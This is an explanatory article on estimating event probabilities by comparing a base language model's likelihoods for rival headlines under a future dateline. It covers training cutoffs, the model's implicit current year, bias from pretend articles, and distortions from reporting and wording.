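# Estimating event probabilities from a base model's likelihoods for future-dated news text

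## What the method is and where the idea comes from

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening words of a sentence, it computes a probability for every word that could come next, and these combine into a probability for any sentence or headline. Some people have proposed using these probabilities to forecast events. The forecaster writes a news headline for each possible outcome, puts a date above it that is later than anything in the model's training data, and compares the headlines' probabilities. If a headline reporting that a government fell is three times as probable as one reporting that it survived, the forecast is a 75% chance that the government falls.

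Whether that number deserves any trust depends on what the probabilities measure, and so on how a model computes them.

### How a model scores a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. At each position, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, conditional on all the tokens before it. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025), a study of whether scores based on these probabilities identify surprising science, gives an example from a research abstract. Llama-3-8B, a Meta model with eight billion adjustable parameters, splits "distortions-sensitive" into "distort", "ions" and "-sensitive". It gave "distort" a probability of 1.97 × 10⁻⁶, or about one in half a million, where the token appeared in the abstract.

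The chain rule gives the probability of a string as the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. Suppose, with invented figures, that each word in the headline "Senate passes budget" is one token. The model assigns a probability of 0.02 to "Senate" as the first word, 0.10 to "passes" after "Senate", and 0.05 to "budget" after "Senate passes". The headline's likelihood, which is the probability the model assigns to this exact string given the text before it, is 0.02 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.0001.

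A likelihood of 0.0001 for the headline "Senate passes budget" is the probability that a text at this point begins with those words, when it could begin in millions of other ways. It is not the probability that the Senate passes the budget. Each added token multiplies the likelihood by another number below one, so a long headline has a tiny likelihood even when it reports a certainty. Only a comparison between headlines can carry information about the event.

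Because the probabilities get so small, researchers usually take logarithms. The surprisal of a token is the negative logarithm of its probability. *Neural Language Models as Psycholinguistic Subjects* (2019), which used surprisal to probe what words a model expects in a given context, takes the logarithm to base 2, so the unit is the bit. Multiplying probabilities is equivalent to adding their surprisals. The three words above have surprisals of 5.64, 3.32 and 4.32 bits, which add up to 13.3 bits. Dividing by the length of the headline, which is 20 bytes (one for each letter or space), gives 0.66 bits per byte. A per-byte figure lets researchers compare models that split text into tokens differently. A lower figure means that the model predicted the text better.

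### Base models and the training cutoff

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. In this stage, called pretraining, developers adjust the model over an enormous body of text to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Most developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on example conversations and on people's ratings of its answers.

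Training a model further after pretraining alters its probabilities. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) summarises earlier studies in which pretrained models' probabilities closely matched the frequency of correct answers, while tuning on human ratings reportedly spoiled the match. How much further training worsens a model's predictions of ordinary text varies considerably with the training method. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026), a paper on models trained only on old text, compares versions of TypewriterLM, whose training text stops in 1913. On text from before that year, the base model scores 1.235 bits per byte, where lower is better. One version with instruction training scores 1.227, which is practically the same, and another scores 1.958. A forecaster who wants to know how likely a sentence would be in a newspaper therefore has reason to start from the base model, whose probabilities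 have not been shifted towards what a helpful assistant would write.

A model's training cutoff is the date after which its training data contains little or no text. Text from after the cutoff is harder to predict. In the same paper, the loss of Talkie-1930, a base model with a 1930 cutoff, rises from 1.138 bits per byte on text from before the cutoff to 1.605 on later text, an increase of 41%. The loss of the modern Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has a 2023 cutoff, rises by 42%. For a 60-byte headline, Talkie's increase adds up to about 28 bits, which makes the headline hundreds of millions of times less likely.

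This penalty need not rule out forecasting. If it lowers the likelihoods of headlines for two rival outcomes by the same factor, it cancels when the forecaster divides one likelihood by the other. Nobody has shown that it does lower them equally. *A Language Model from 1913* scored later text in general and did not compare rival outcomes.

The cutoff also marks where forecasting begins. A model whose training data include news of an election can assign a high likelihood to the right headline simply because it has seen the result. For this reason, *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* calls for a strict time boundary between training and test data, and says leaks will become more common as developers keep updating their models.

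### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is one of two standards forecasters use to judge probabilities. A forecaster is calibrated if events to which they assign 70% happen about 70% of the time. One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is calibrated, because events given a 70% chance should fail to happen about 30% of the time.

The Brier score of a single forecast is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The score for a set of forecasts is the average of their individual scores. An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better. Answering 50% to every question scores 0.25, so 0.25 is used as the baseline for a forecaster who knows nothing.

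Calibration alone does not guarantee a good Brier score. A forecaster who gives 70% to ten events, seven of which happen, is perfectly calibrated but scores 0.21. A forecaster who gives 90% to those seven and 10% to the other three scores 0.01. So a method that turns likelihoods into probabilities has to be calibrated and also give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that don't.

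### Sempere's pair of sentences

The simplest form of the idea appears in Nuño Sempere's February 2023 blog post *Straightforwardly eliciting probabilities from GPT-3*, a project of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute. Sempere proposed writing down a prediction and its negation, then comparing the probabilities that GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of the time, assigns to them. His example was "Putin will be the president of Russia in 2023" and the same sentence with "not" after "will". He illustrated the calculation with made-up figures. If the first sentence has a probability of 9 × 10⁻ᴺ and the second 10⁻ᴺ, where N is some large number, then the probability that Putin will be president is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%.

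Sempere himself raised two problems with the idea. The negated sentence is one word longer, so its probability may be systematically lower regardless of the facts about Putin. OpenAI's interface also did not appear to offer a way to get the likelihood of a whole sentence, so the idea went untested.

He did get forecasts out of GPT-3 in other ways. One was to ask a question ending in "[Yes/No]" and compare the probabilities of the tokens "Yes" and "No". Another was to ask directly for a percentage, which did poorly until he added a template that led the model through historical base rates. He wrote that the results "appear to be quite mediocre as of 2023-02-06" and abandoned further work on them. That judgment applies only to the forecasts he obtained, which came from a model now several generations old and included none from the sentence pair. People sometimes mistake it for a judgment on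 reading forecasts from likelihoods.

### Adding a date

Sempere's sentences are predictions, so their likelihoods are hard to interpret. The probability of "Putin will be the president of Russia in 2023" depends partly on how often people make such predictions, and few writers predict that a sitting president will stay in office. The fuller form of the method replaces the prediction with a report written as if after the event. The report begins with a future dateline, which is a publication date later than the model's training cutoff.

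Suppose the question is whether the US Senate will pass a budget by the end of June 2027, and the model's training data stop in 2025. The forecaster supplies a header with the name of a newspaper and the date 1 July 2027. The header only sets the context, and nobody scores it. Then the forecaster computes the likelihood of one headline for each outcome, given that header. With invented figures again:

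| Headline | Word 1 | Word 2 | Word 3 | Likelihood | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate passes budget | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 71% |
| Senate rejects budget | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.00004 | 29% |

The ratio of the two likelihoods is 2.5 to 1. The forecaster converts them to probabilities by dividing each by their sum. With more outcomes, the probability of outcome *i* is its likelihood divided by the sum of the likelihoods over the outcome set, the list of mutually exclusive outcomes under comparison. The word "Senate" has the same likelihood in each row, so it cancels out. Summing only these two likelihoods treats passage and rejection as the only possibilities, so the forecaster would need to add another headline to cover the case where the Senate never votes.

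The method is attractive because it uses text prediction, the one thing that pretraining directly teaches. The forecaster does not ask the model a question, so the result does not depend on how developers have trained an assistant to answer questions about the future. There is only indirect evidence on whether this gives better forecasts than asking a model for a probability.

The 71% is a probability of the event only if a passed budget is about as likely to lead to the words "Senate passes budget" as a rejected one is to lead to "Senate rejects budget". Jacob Hilton, a co-author of work on getting GPT-3 to express its uncertainty in words, explained the problem in TechTalks' *Can GPT-3 be honest when it speaks nonsense?* (2022). He said a language model's output probabilities show confidence that a claim will appear in a particular form of words, which is different from confidence in the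 claim. If a fact has twenty natural phrasings, each one gets a small share of the probability, however certain the fact is.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger et al., 2023) gives the fullest theoretical account of what a dated prompt does. The paper is about using very capable models safely, but its account applies to any base model. It compares pretraining to learning to predict a camera, where the camera is the whole process that turns events in the world into online writing and then into a scraped and filtered training set. A good predictor of this camera would need some internal model of the world, because the world shapes what people write. The model treats a prompt as observed text, which is evidence about the world, and predicts what would follow in the sort of world that produces such text.

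On this account, a forecaster can condition only on text, not on facts. The words "New York Times, 1 July 2027" would appear in a real article from that day, but they could also appear in a novel, a prank or a mislabelled web page. Hubinger and colleagues likewise note that typing the newspaper's name does not condition the model on an article really appearing at nytimes.com. Training text also comes in no strict chronological order, so a document's date is a hidden quantity that the model has to estimate. Hubinger and colleagues consider it unclear whether a model trained only on the past will generalize to later dates.

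An earlier experiment gives some reason to hope that the method can work. In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021) trained a version of Google's T5 model to fill in missing names and dates in news from 2010 to 2018, with a label such as "year: 2014" in front of each text. They then tested it on articles from 2019 and 2020, scoring its answers by word overlap with the right answer, where 100 is perfect. The model with year labels scored 29.5, against 27.8 for a model trained on the same articles without labels. On a separate set of facts that change over time, such as which club a footballer plays for, the scores were 22.2 and 19.8.

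These gains are modest, and the test period was not wholly new, because the underlying T5 model had already learned from web pages collected in April 2019. The model was also trained with the date labels, whereas a forecaster who types a date above a headline relies on what the model has learned from ordinary datelines. Still, the experiment shows that a date can improve a model's predictions of text from beyond its training period.

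### How much direct work exists

Nine differently worded searches of preprint servers and the wider web in early December 2026 found no study that scores contrasting headlines under a future dateline and checks the resulting probabilities against events. Such searches can miss a blog post or an unpublished experiment, but there is no body of results to summarise, so any judgement of how well the method works has to be inferred from work on related methods.

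The work closest in name to this method is *Leveraging Log Probabilities in Language Models to Forecast Future Events* (Soru and Marshall, 2025), but the token probabilities it uses are those of figures in a stated forecast. Soru and Marshall asked OpenAI's GPT-4o how probable an event was and, instead of taking its top answer, averaged all the answers it might have given, weighted by their probabilities. If the answers were "70%" with a probability of 0.6 and "40%" with 0.2, the estimate would be 62.5%. Their system generated 150 forecasts in February 2024, which they checked that October. On the 72 forecasts they kept for testing, it had a Brier score of 0.186, against 0.236 for plain GPT-4o. The system also retrieved recent news and trends, and they corrected its probabilities using the other forecasts, so the comparison doesn't show how much the token probabilities contributed.

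Other researchers have used related methods. *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) includes forecasts taken from the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" under a prompt that states today's date, which is Sempere's question format with a dateline added. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025), some prompts have the model write a scene set after the event, in which the outcome is revealed. This also treats the future as past, but the forecast comes from what the model writes, not from the likelihoods of competing texts. In *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, Li and Flanigan aimed to model the probability of future texts from a dated history of earlier ones. Their models outperformed strong models that ignored time, but they did not turn the probabilities into forecasts of events.

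*Not quite Sherlock Holmes* (2025) reports the most discouraging related result. It compared the probabilities that language models assign to sentences describing events, and found that these probabilities do not reliably distinguish impossible events from improbable ones. The sentences had no datelines and did not come from newspapers, so the result does not transfer directly. But the headline method also depends on inferring how likely an event is from the probability of text describing it, and recognizing an impossible event should be easier than estimating the odds of a close Senate vote.

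## Choosing the model and making it treat the date as real

Before writing any headlines, a forecaster has to choose a base model and decide how to present the date so that the model's probabilities describe news from that date. Both decisions depend on the model's training cutoff, which is often uncertain.

### Where the training text stops

If the event lies in the future, no model can have read about the result, but the training cutoff still matters because it sets how far ahead the model has to predict, and a shorter gap is better. *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) found that the grammar and topics of web text change steadily over time, and that models predict text less well the further it is from their training period, especially when it was written after that period rather than before. Dhingra and colleagues saw the same asymmetry in news models each trained on a single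 year. Earlier research summarised in *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a paper on models of pre-1918 Polish, found that making a model larger does not by itself solve this problem. So among base models of similar quality, the one with the latest cutoff is the natural choice.

A forecaster who tests the method on past events also needs to know how late news of the results could have entered the model's training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that developers publish cutoff dates to tell users when answers may become unreliable, and do not guarantee that the training data contains nothing later. A model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. The release date is a much firmer limit because most developers do not change a model's parameters after releasing it, and a forecaster who has downloaded the parameters can be sure they have not changed.

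Asking the model for its cutoff can also mislead. *LLMLagBench* (2025) estimates cutoffs by asking models about dated events and finding where their answers get worse. xAI's Grok-4 gave its cutoff as November 2023 when asked directly, but it answered well on events up to late 2024, which agrees with xAI's declared cutoff of November 2024.

Some kinds of text in the training data can also end well before a model's official cutoff. The documentation for the OLMo-2 base models, an open family from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a cutoff of December 2023. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that text from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets US interest rates, stops in November 2022 in the corpus for the first stage of pretraining. Unless the smaller second stage added newer text, a forecaster who asks these models about interest rates is relying on committee text that ends about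 a year before the official cutoff.

### The implicit present

One way to estimate the cutoff works directly on base models and uses only verb tense. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) gave models openings such as "In 1960 there" and compared the total probability of "was" and "were" as the next word with that of "is", "are" and "will". These five words took over 90% of the probability, on average, in every model tested. The first year in which the present and future forms outweigh the past ones is the model's implicit present, which the paper calls the associative current year. For example, with invented figures, if a model gives 0.80 to the past forms and 0.12 to the others after "In 2022 there", but 0.35 and 0.58 after "In 2023 there", its implicit present is 2023.

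Across 13 base models, the implicit present differed from the documented cutoff by 0.85 years on average. An older method, which picks the month whose version of Wikipedia text the model predicts best, was off by 2.71 years on average and gave too early a date for all 13 models.

The verb-tense estimates were also mostly early, by one or two years for eight of the models, and late for one. Adding a month to the opening, as in "In 2023 May there", cut the average error to 0.75 years but put OLMo2-7B's present in January 2029, five years after its cutoff. The test can therefore expose a stated cutoff that is wrong by several years, but it can't show whether a model has read about an election held three months after that date. Anyone testing the method on past events still needs the release date.

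The implicit present comes from the training text. Van Adrichem and colleagues counted which verbs follow "In [year] there" in OLMo-2's pretraining data, and the counts closely matched the models' probabilities. When pretraining moved to its second corpus, the implicit present rose from 2021 to 2023 in the smaller model and from 2022 to 2024 in the larger one. Later instruction training left it roughly unchanged.

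Prompting also did little to change the implicit present. Van Adrichem and colleagues gave models a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) that said "The current year is" followed by a target year, for every year from 1900 to 2250. A version of OLMo2-1B that they had trained to expect such prompts gave the target year 94.6% of the time when asked for the current year. Its implicit present matched the target only 1.7% of the time and always stayed between 2019 and 2030. With 2041 as the stated year, the implicit present was 2024.

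These experiments used different kinds of model, which matters for a forecaster who plans to use a base model:

| Experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit present against documented cutoff | 13 base models | Average error 0.85 years |
| Naming the latest holder of a title or office | Base versions of OLMo2-1B and 7B | Up to date for 4% of prompts, correct but out of date for 81% |
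| Moving the implicit present with a system prompt | Two instruction-trained versions of OLMo2-1B | Matched the target for 1.4% and 1.7% of years |
| The same, on newer models | Nine tuned Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5 models | Matched the target for 0.3% to 53.3% of years |

The prompting experiments did not test base models, and none of the prompts looked like a newspaper. A base model might accept a dateline more readily than an assistant would, because it has no fixed answer about the current year for the dateline to contradict. When the base versions of OLMo-2 completed phrases such as "Today, the year is", they gave different years for different phrases, and the year they chose had a probability of only about 6%. After instruction training, the answer was always 2023. However, base models do have a firm link between years and verb tenses, and the same link resisted prompting in the tuned models.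 A base model would therefore probably also keep describing 2026 in the future tense under a 2027 dateline, though this is an inference.

How much a bias against finished events would distort a forecast would depend on the headlines. "Senate passes budget" and "Senate rejects budget" both report something finished, so the bias would lower both likelihoods and largely cancel in the ratio. It may not cancel for a strike, where the headline is "Rail workers walk out" if the strike happens but may be "Rail union to resume talks" if it does not. The second headline looks ahead, so a model whose implicit present is 2025 may favour it simply because it treats 2027 as the future.

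In the experiment on titles and offices, the base models usually gave outdated answers when completing sentences such as "The most recent Summer Olympics was held in the city of". A model given a future dateline may therefore base its predictions on facts that were already out of date at its training cutoff. A forecaster can reduce this problem by choosing headlines that don't depend on who holds an office, or by naming the holder in the text above the headline.

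### Real articles and pretend ones

Even a model that registers the date may not treat the article as genuine. With few exceptions, such as magazines that print next month's date on the cover, no training text dated after the cutoff was a real report from that date. Hubinger and colleagues argue that such a model may respond to a future date by predicting a "counterfactual present", meaning text that someone would write today while claiming to write from the future. Given the training data, a document written now with a false date may be more probable than a real one from the future.

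They also give reasons why the model might not treat a future date as a sign of fiction. Training text comes from many years, so the collection could plausibly run a little later than the model's latest examples. The model can't tell exactly when the collection ends, and developers do sometimes continue training a model on newer text. This depends on what the model has learned about where its training data come from. If it has learned a strict limit at the cutoff, a later dateline may do nothing but signal fiction. If the limit is vague, a date six months past the cutoff should be much less likely to be read as fiction than one ten years past it.

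Hubinger and colleagues had informal evidence in early 2023. They asked text-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, to judge whether excerpts from newspaper articles were authentic. It often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, even when the text gave no obvious clue to its year. But it could reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same article dated 2100. It also accepted an article about the Democrats' success in midterm elections when the date was in a year without midterms, and an article about snow in New York dated July. These errors show that the model made little use of the date, so its judgments about future dates are weak evidence.

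They also noticed that GPT-3.5 tended to use "today" to mean the actual present, even when instructed to write from a later date. They "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. They removed from their paper an example in which a future date seemed to produce better answers, because further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. Text-davinci-002 had also been instruction-trained, so it is a poor guide to base models.

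Later evidence is still indirect. Van Adrichem and colleagues scored whole sentences such as "The election was contentious in 2019" and "The election is contentious in 2019", varying the year between 1900 and 2250. In all six models for which they plotted the results, the likelihood of both versions rose towards the cutoff and fell sharply there, as the strict-limit account would predict. But the year comes last in these sentences, so much of the fall may only mean that later years seldom appear in the training text. The headline method would avoid that part of the effect because it never scores the date.

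They also tried openings that implied a year without stating it, such as "During the Winter Olympics in Milan and Cortina, there", which refers to 2026. The continuations were mostly in the past tense, for future events as much as for old ones. A forecaster is therefore better off writing the year in figures than implying it with a future event.

### How pretend articles distort the forecast

Suppose, with invented figures, that the question is whether railway workers will strike in July 2027. Under the dateline, 80% of the model's weight is on pretend articles, in which a strike happens 60% of the time because made-up news leans towards drama. The other 20% is on real articles, in which a strike happens 30% of the time. The reading is

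0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54

The forecaster reports 54%, although the model's probability for the real world is 30%. Rewording the headlines can't remove this error, because the probabilities describe the wrong kind of article.

If the forecaster knew both the 80% weight of pretend articles and the 60% probability within them, they could calculate the real-world probability as (0.54 − 0.8 × 0.6) / 0.2 = 0.30. This result is very sensitive to the weight. If the forecaster estimated the weight at 70%, the same reading would give (0.54 − 0.7 × 0.6) / 0.3 = 0.40.

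The weights also have to be those among articles about the possible strike, and these can differ from the weights among all articles with that dateline. If pretend articles are three times as likely as real ones to be about the possible strike, an 80% weight on pretend articles overall becomes 92% among the relevant ones, and the reading rises to 58%.

It is safer to reduce the weight of pretend articles before scoring anything. Hubinger and colleagues suggest adding observations that a joke or a story would be unlikely to contain, such as the same page appearing on several different days, or reports about it from other reliable sources. A forecaster could also put a column of routine items in the newspaper's usual style above the scored headline, such as share prices, a weather report and a local planning decision. If that column is four times as probable in a real newspaper as in a pretend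 one, the odds of pretence fall from 4:1 to 1:1, and the reading falls to 45%. If it is eight times as probable, the reading is 40%. Nobody has measured how far such padding moves an actual base model. The padding also has to be neutral, since an invented item about railway pay would change the forecast for reasons unrelated to pretence.

### Training a model on dated text

Hubinger and colleagues proposed two remedies that change the training. One is to present the text in order of date, so that the model always predicts text later than anything it has seen, as it would when predicting next month's news. They worried that the model would mostly practice predicting only a few minutes or days ahead, which would not prepare it for longer gaps.

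*Specialists Learn Faster* (2026), which compares chronological pretraining with the usual shuffled order, suggests another drawback. Reordering the documents leaves the total loss unchanged but changes the objective at each stage. In a chronological window the documents come from around the same time, so knowing the year helps prediction much less than it does in a shuffled window. A future dateline may therefore have less effect on a model trained chronologically. The paper did not test forecasting from datelines, so this too is an inference.

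The other remedy is to label every training document with its true date and web address. The forecaster can then set the date field to July 2027 and the address field to a newspaper's website. Unlike an ordinary dateline, the label distinguishes when a document was written from when its story is set, so a novel written in 2024 and set in 2027 would be labeled 2024. Hubinger and colleagues stress that developers must keep the labels accurate in training. A false date at forecasting time does no harm because the model doesn't learn from it.

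Dhingra and colleagues ran the closest test of labelling, using a year-labelled T5 model. Besides word overlap, they measured perplexity, which is average surprisal on a different scale (lower is better). On news from the training years, perplexity was 11.33 with labels and 11.68 without. On news from 2019 and 2020, it was 13.58 with labels and 14.37 without, so perplexity still rose on later text, but it rose less with labels. Separate models for each year did much worse. Their perplexity rose from 13.62 on the training years to 23.30 on the later years, for which the 2018 model was used.

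On facts that vary with time, none of the models, labelled or not, could predict a change that came after the training period. The labelled model did better on 2019 and 2020 because it more reliably carried forward the facts that had stayed the same. This makes sense because the labels show when each fact held, so the last known answer is the obvious one for a later year, while predicting a change would require picking one particular successor among many.

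*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for elections. It describes ChronoGPT-Instruct, a family of small models, each trained only on text up to a certain date. To check for leaks, the developers had the models complete a sequence of presidents with the name of the most recent one. The models gave the wrong name for five elections after the relevant cutoff. For 2000, 2008 and 2024 they named the sitting president, although the constitution barred that president from another term in 2000 and 2008.

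These failures are less serious than they look, because both tests scored only the model's top answer. Suppose a club's manager has a 70% chance of keeping the job next year, and each of five possible successors has a 6% chance. A perfect forecaster would always name the current manager and never predict a change. The headline method needs the 70% to be right, and top answers can't show whether it is.

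Dhingra and colleagues examined how models' probabilities changed with the year in the prompt, but did not test whether those probabilities were calibrated. They took questions that a model had answered correctly for 2018 and moved the year forward from 2019 to 2029. The likelihood of the old answer fell in every model, and in the labelled model it fell faster for facts that had changed before. They also wrote 86 questions about the future whose answers were cities or countries. The models' uncertainty was highest for things that change often, such as the host city of the NBA All-Star Game, and lowest for things that never change, such as the location of the Space Needle. The labelled model's uncertainty about slow-changing and fixed facts stayed flat until 2022 and then grew, even for landmarks that will not move. So the labels gave a sensible pattern for roughly the first four years after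 the training data, and a less sensible one after that.

Li and Flanigan tried to predict how text itself would change. They adapted GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to abstracts of language-processing papers from 2003 to 2019 and tested it on abstracts from 2021. Their best version raised or lowered each word's probability according to how its use had changed over the preceding years. Its perplexity was 19.81, against 22.76 for a version trained on all the earlier abstracts without using their dates and 21.06 for the best alternative that ignored dates. The gap was wider on content words, which exclude words like "the" and "of", at 82.43 against 102.03 and 92.06. In blind ratings, researchers judged that 33% of the best version's generated abstracts had a topic that was new or in step with recent research, against 8% for the version trained on all years.

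This is good evidence that models can extrapolate gradual trends, such as the growing use of the word "pretrain" after 2018. Whether a strike takes place in a given month is a different kind of question, and Li and Flanigan warn that random events and new names can't be predicted this way.

More recent projects mostly use dates to keep later text out of a model, which is useful for testing. In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six small GPT-2-style models from scratch, each on web text from a different two-year period between 2013 and 2024. For a question about a given year, the system ignores the models trained on later periods and combines the probabilities of the rest. On a test of 10,063 questions whose answers change over time, this cut errors that relied on future knowledge by up to 15%. The system was somewhat weaker in general ability, averaging 0.496 on standard benchmarks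 against 0.525 for a single model trained on all the text.

TiMoE would give a forecaster the same probabilities for 2027 as for 2024, because a date of 2027 rules out none of its six models. Faro and colleagues sorted documents by the date a web crawler collected them, which can be years after they were written. This keeps later text out of the earlier slices, but it can also put older text in later slices, making them less representative of their own periods.

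Several other families have a fixed cutoff by design:

| Models | Training text ends | Parameters |
|---|---|---|
| ChronoGPT-Instruct | End of each year, 1999–2024 | 1.55 billion |
| DatedGPT-Instruct | End of each year, 2013–2024 | 1.34 billion |
| Point-in-time models | Monthly, 2013–2024 | Up to 4 billion |
| Ranke-4B | Several dates, 1913–1946 | 4 billion |
| TypewriterLM | Before 1913 | 7.24 billion |

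The figures for the first two come from *Reading or Remembering?*, and those for the last two from *Wieszcz-XIX*. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* produced the monthly series using a trillion tokens of web text, and found that greater scale narrows the gap in ability between date-limited models and ordinary ones. With these families, a forecaster can put the same question to models with many different cutoffs. However, the models are small, and the first two are instruction-trained versions. Later text can also get into the training data when documents have the wrong publication dates, as *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* acknowledges. A fixed cutoff also doesn't make a model more likely to treat a later dateline as real. For a question about next year, a large recent base model with an ordinary dateline is probably still the better choice, provided that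 the dateline passes some checks.

### Checking a dateline

The quickest check is to run the verb-tense test under the dateline. The forecaster puts the newspaper's name and 1 July 2027 at the top, starts a sentence with "In 2026 there", and compares the model's probabilities for "was" and "were" with those for "is", "are" and "will". The past forms should be more likely, because 2026 is over by July 2027. If they aren't, the model is still treating its cutoff as the present, and comparing headlines that differ in how complete they make an event sound will give biased odds.

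A second test, which needs no knowledge of the future, is whether the model's probabilities follow the calendar. "Polls open in US presidential election" should be far more probable in text dated 7 November 2028 than in text dated 7 November 2027, and "Snow closes New York schools" should be more probable in January than in July. Text-davinci-002 failed on cues of this kind, and a base model that also fails on them is not using the date well enough for forecasting.

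The forecaster should then score the real pair of headlines under a series of dates, for instance every month from a year before the cutoff to a year or two after it. This resembles what Dhingra and colleagues did when they moved the year forward to 2029. The reading may change as the date moves, and it should for an event with a deadline. But it should not jump at the cutoff, because the end of data collection has no effect on events. Suppose the reading for a rail strike is 29%, 31% and 30% in the last three months before the cutoff, and 49%, 52% and 54% in the three months after it. The most likely explanation is that the model has switched from treating the text as real news to treating it as invented news. A smaller rise is harder to interpret, because seasonal patterns and the model's growing uncertainty also change the reading. Scoring a few unrelated questions under the same dates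 helps to separate these causes.

The forecaster should also compare formats for the date. The same date can appear in a newspaper masthead, a news agency's opening line, a web page with an address and a time stamp, or a bare label like the one in Dhingra and colleagues' experiment. If the masthead gives 35% and the web page 55%, the choice of format matters more than most of the evidence about the strike. The forecaster should choose the format that does best on the tense and calendar tests before looking at the forecast, because choosing afterwards makes it too easy to pick the format whose forecast matches what they already believed.

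Finally, the forecaster can generate a hundred articles under the dateline and check whether the model is producing news or something else. Signs of pretence include "today" used for a date before the cutoff, "by 2027" in an article supposedly written in 2027, and inventions or disasters that no ordinary week would contain. If 40 of the 100 look pretend, the weight of pretence is around 40%, give or take about ten percentage points. That estimate is too rough for the algebra above but good enough for comparing formats.

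The model has to generate text at a sampling temperature of 1, where it picks each token with the probability it assigns to that token. At a temperature of zero it always picks the most probable token, and Hubinger and colleagues found that OpenAI's base model davinci then produced mostly repetition and memorised text.

Reading a hundred articles is slow and subjective. *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark of how well language models represent the past, suggests a way to automate part of the work. It uses a program trained on 4,325 texts from 1700 to 2020 to estimate when a passage was written. It compares the estimated date of a model's passage with the target date, then checks whether the error is unusual for genuine passages of similar date and length. A forecaster could build the same tool from recent news. It would show whether the model's articles under a 2027 dateline read like the latest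 news in the training data or like news from several years earlier, though it could not recognise the style of 2027 itself.

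## Writing the outcomes and turning likelihoods into odds

Once a dateline passes these checks, the forecaster writes a headline for each outcome and converts the headlines' likelihoods into odds. In the Senate example, each headline's share of the combined likelihood served as the probability of its outcome. Whether that shortcut is safe depends on what goes into a likelihood.

### Three factors in every likelihood

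Suppose port workers have a contract that ends on 30 June 2027, and the question is whether they will strike on 1 July. The forecaster scores two headlines, "Port workers begin strike" and "Port workers avert strike", under a dateline of 2 July.

Imagine all the articles that newspapers might print under that dateline, across every way the future could go. A perfect predictor of text would give a headline a likelihood equal to the share of those articles that carry it. Three quantities determine how many do. The event probability is the chance that the outcome happens. The reporting factor is the expected number of articles that the outcome produces if it happens. The wording factor is the proportion of those articles that have exactly this headline. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of articles with the headline, and dividing by N, the expected number of articles of every kind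 under the dateline, gives the likelihood:

likelihood = event probability × reporting factor × wording factor / N

N is the same for both headlines, provided that newspapers print about as many articles in total whichever outcome occurs. It cancels when the forecaster divides one likelihood by the other:

likelihood ratio = event odds × reporting ratio × wording ratio

Only the event odds are the forecast. The other two ratios would distort the result even if the model predicted text perfectly. The formula also assumes that each headline reports only one of the outcomes and that the model treats the dateline as real, since events have different probabilities in made-up articles.

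Here are invented figures for the port strike:

| Outcome | Event probability | Reporting factor | Wording factor | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strike | 0.3 | 5 | 2 | 3.0 |
| No strike | 0.7 | 1 | 6 | 4.2 |

A strike produces five times as many articles as an averted strike. The wording factors are per thousand articles, so 2 in every 1,000 articles about a strike have the headline "Port workers begin strike", and 6 in every 1,000 articles about an averted strike have "Port workers avert strike". The second figure is higher because there are fewer ways to report an averted strike. News of a real one might lead with queues of ships, empty shelves or the minister's response.

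The naive estimate is 3.0 / (3.0 + 4.2), or 42%, although the model's probability of a strike is 30%. The reporting ratio of 5 and the wording ratio of 1/3 together multiply the true odds by 5/3. These distortions partly cancel, so correcting only one of them would make the estimate worse.

Wagner and Abend (2025) similarly argue in *Express Your Doubts* that the probabilities of completions match the probabilities of events only if the training text consists of faithful reports that appear as often as the events occur. They conclude that people should have the model state event probabilities instead of reading them from token probabilities. The formula also implies that token probabilities are distorted, but it reduces the distortion to two ratios, which a forecaster might be able to estimate.

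Their analysis also gives a reason to score reports instead of predictions like Sempere's. A writer who has to guess the outcome and wants to be right will always name the likelier one. If a strike has a 30% chance, every such writer predicts no strike, so the likelihoods of their predictions carry almost no information about the 30%. A reporter writing on 2 July reports a strike in 30% of futures.

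### Evidence from matched sentences

Linguists have a similar problem when they use likelihoods to test a model's grammar, because the likelihood of a sentence also depends on what it says. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat the probability of a string as a sum over every message its writer might have intended, and over whether the writer expressed that message grammatically:

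P(string) = Σ P(string | message, grammatical or not) × P(grammatical or not | message) × P(message)

To keep the mathematics simple, they count each choice of wording as a separate message, so every message has exactly one grammatical string. Their message probability therefore covers all three factors in the port-strike formula.

From this they derive that the probability of a grammatical sentence is roughly the probability of its message. The probability of the same sentence with a grammatical error is roughly that figure multiplied by a small constant, which reflects how unlikely the error is. The two probabilities should therefore rise and fall together across messages. They tested this on about 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language. Each pair contained a grammatical sentence and an ungrammatical one with much the same meaning. The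 log-probabilities of the two sentences were strongly correlated, and the correlation was generally weaker for pairs whose meanings differed more.

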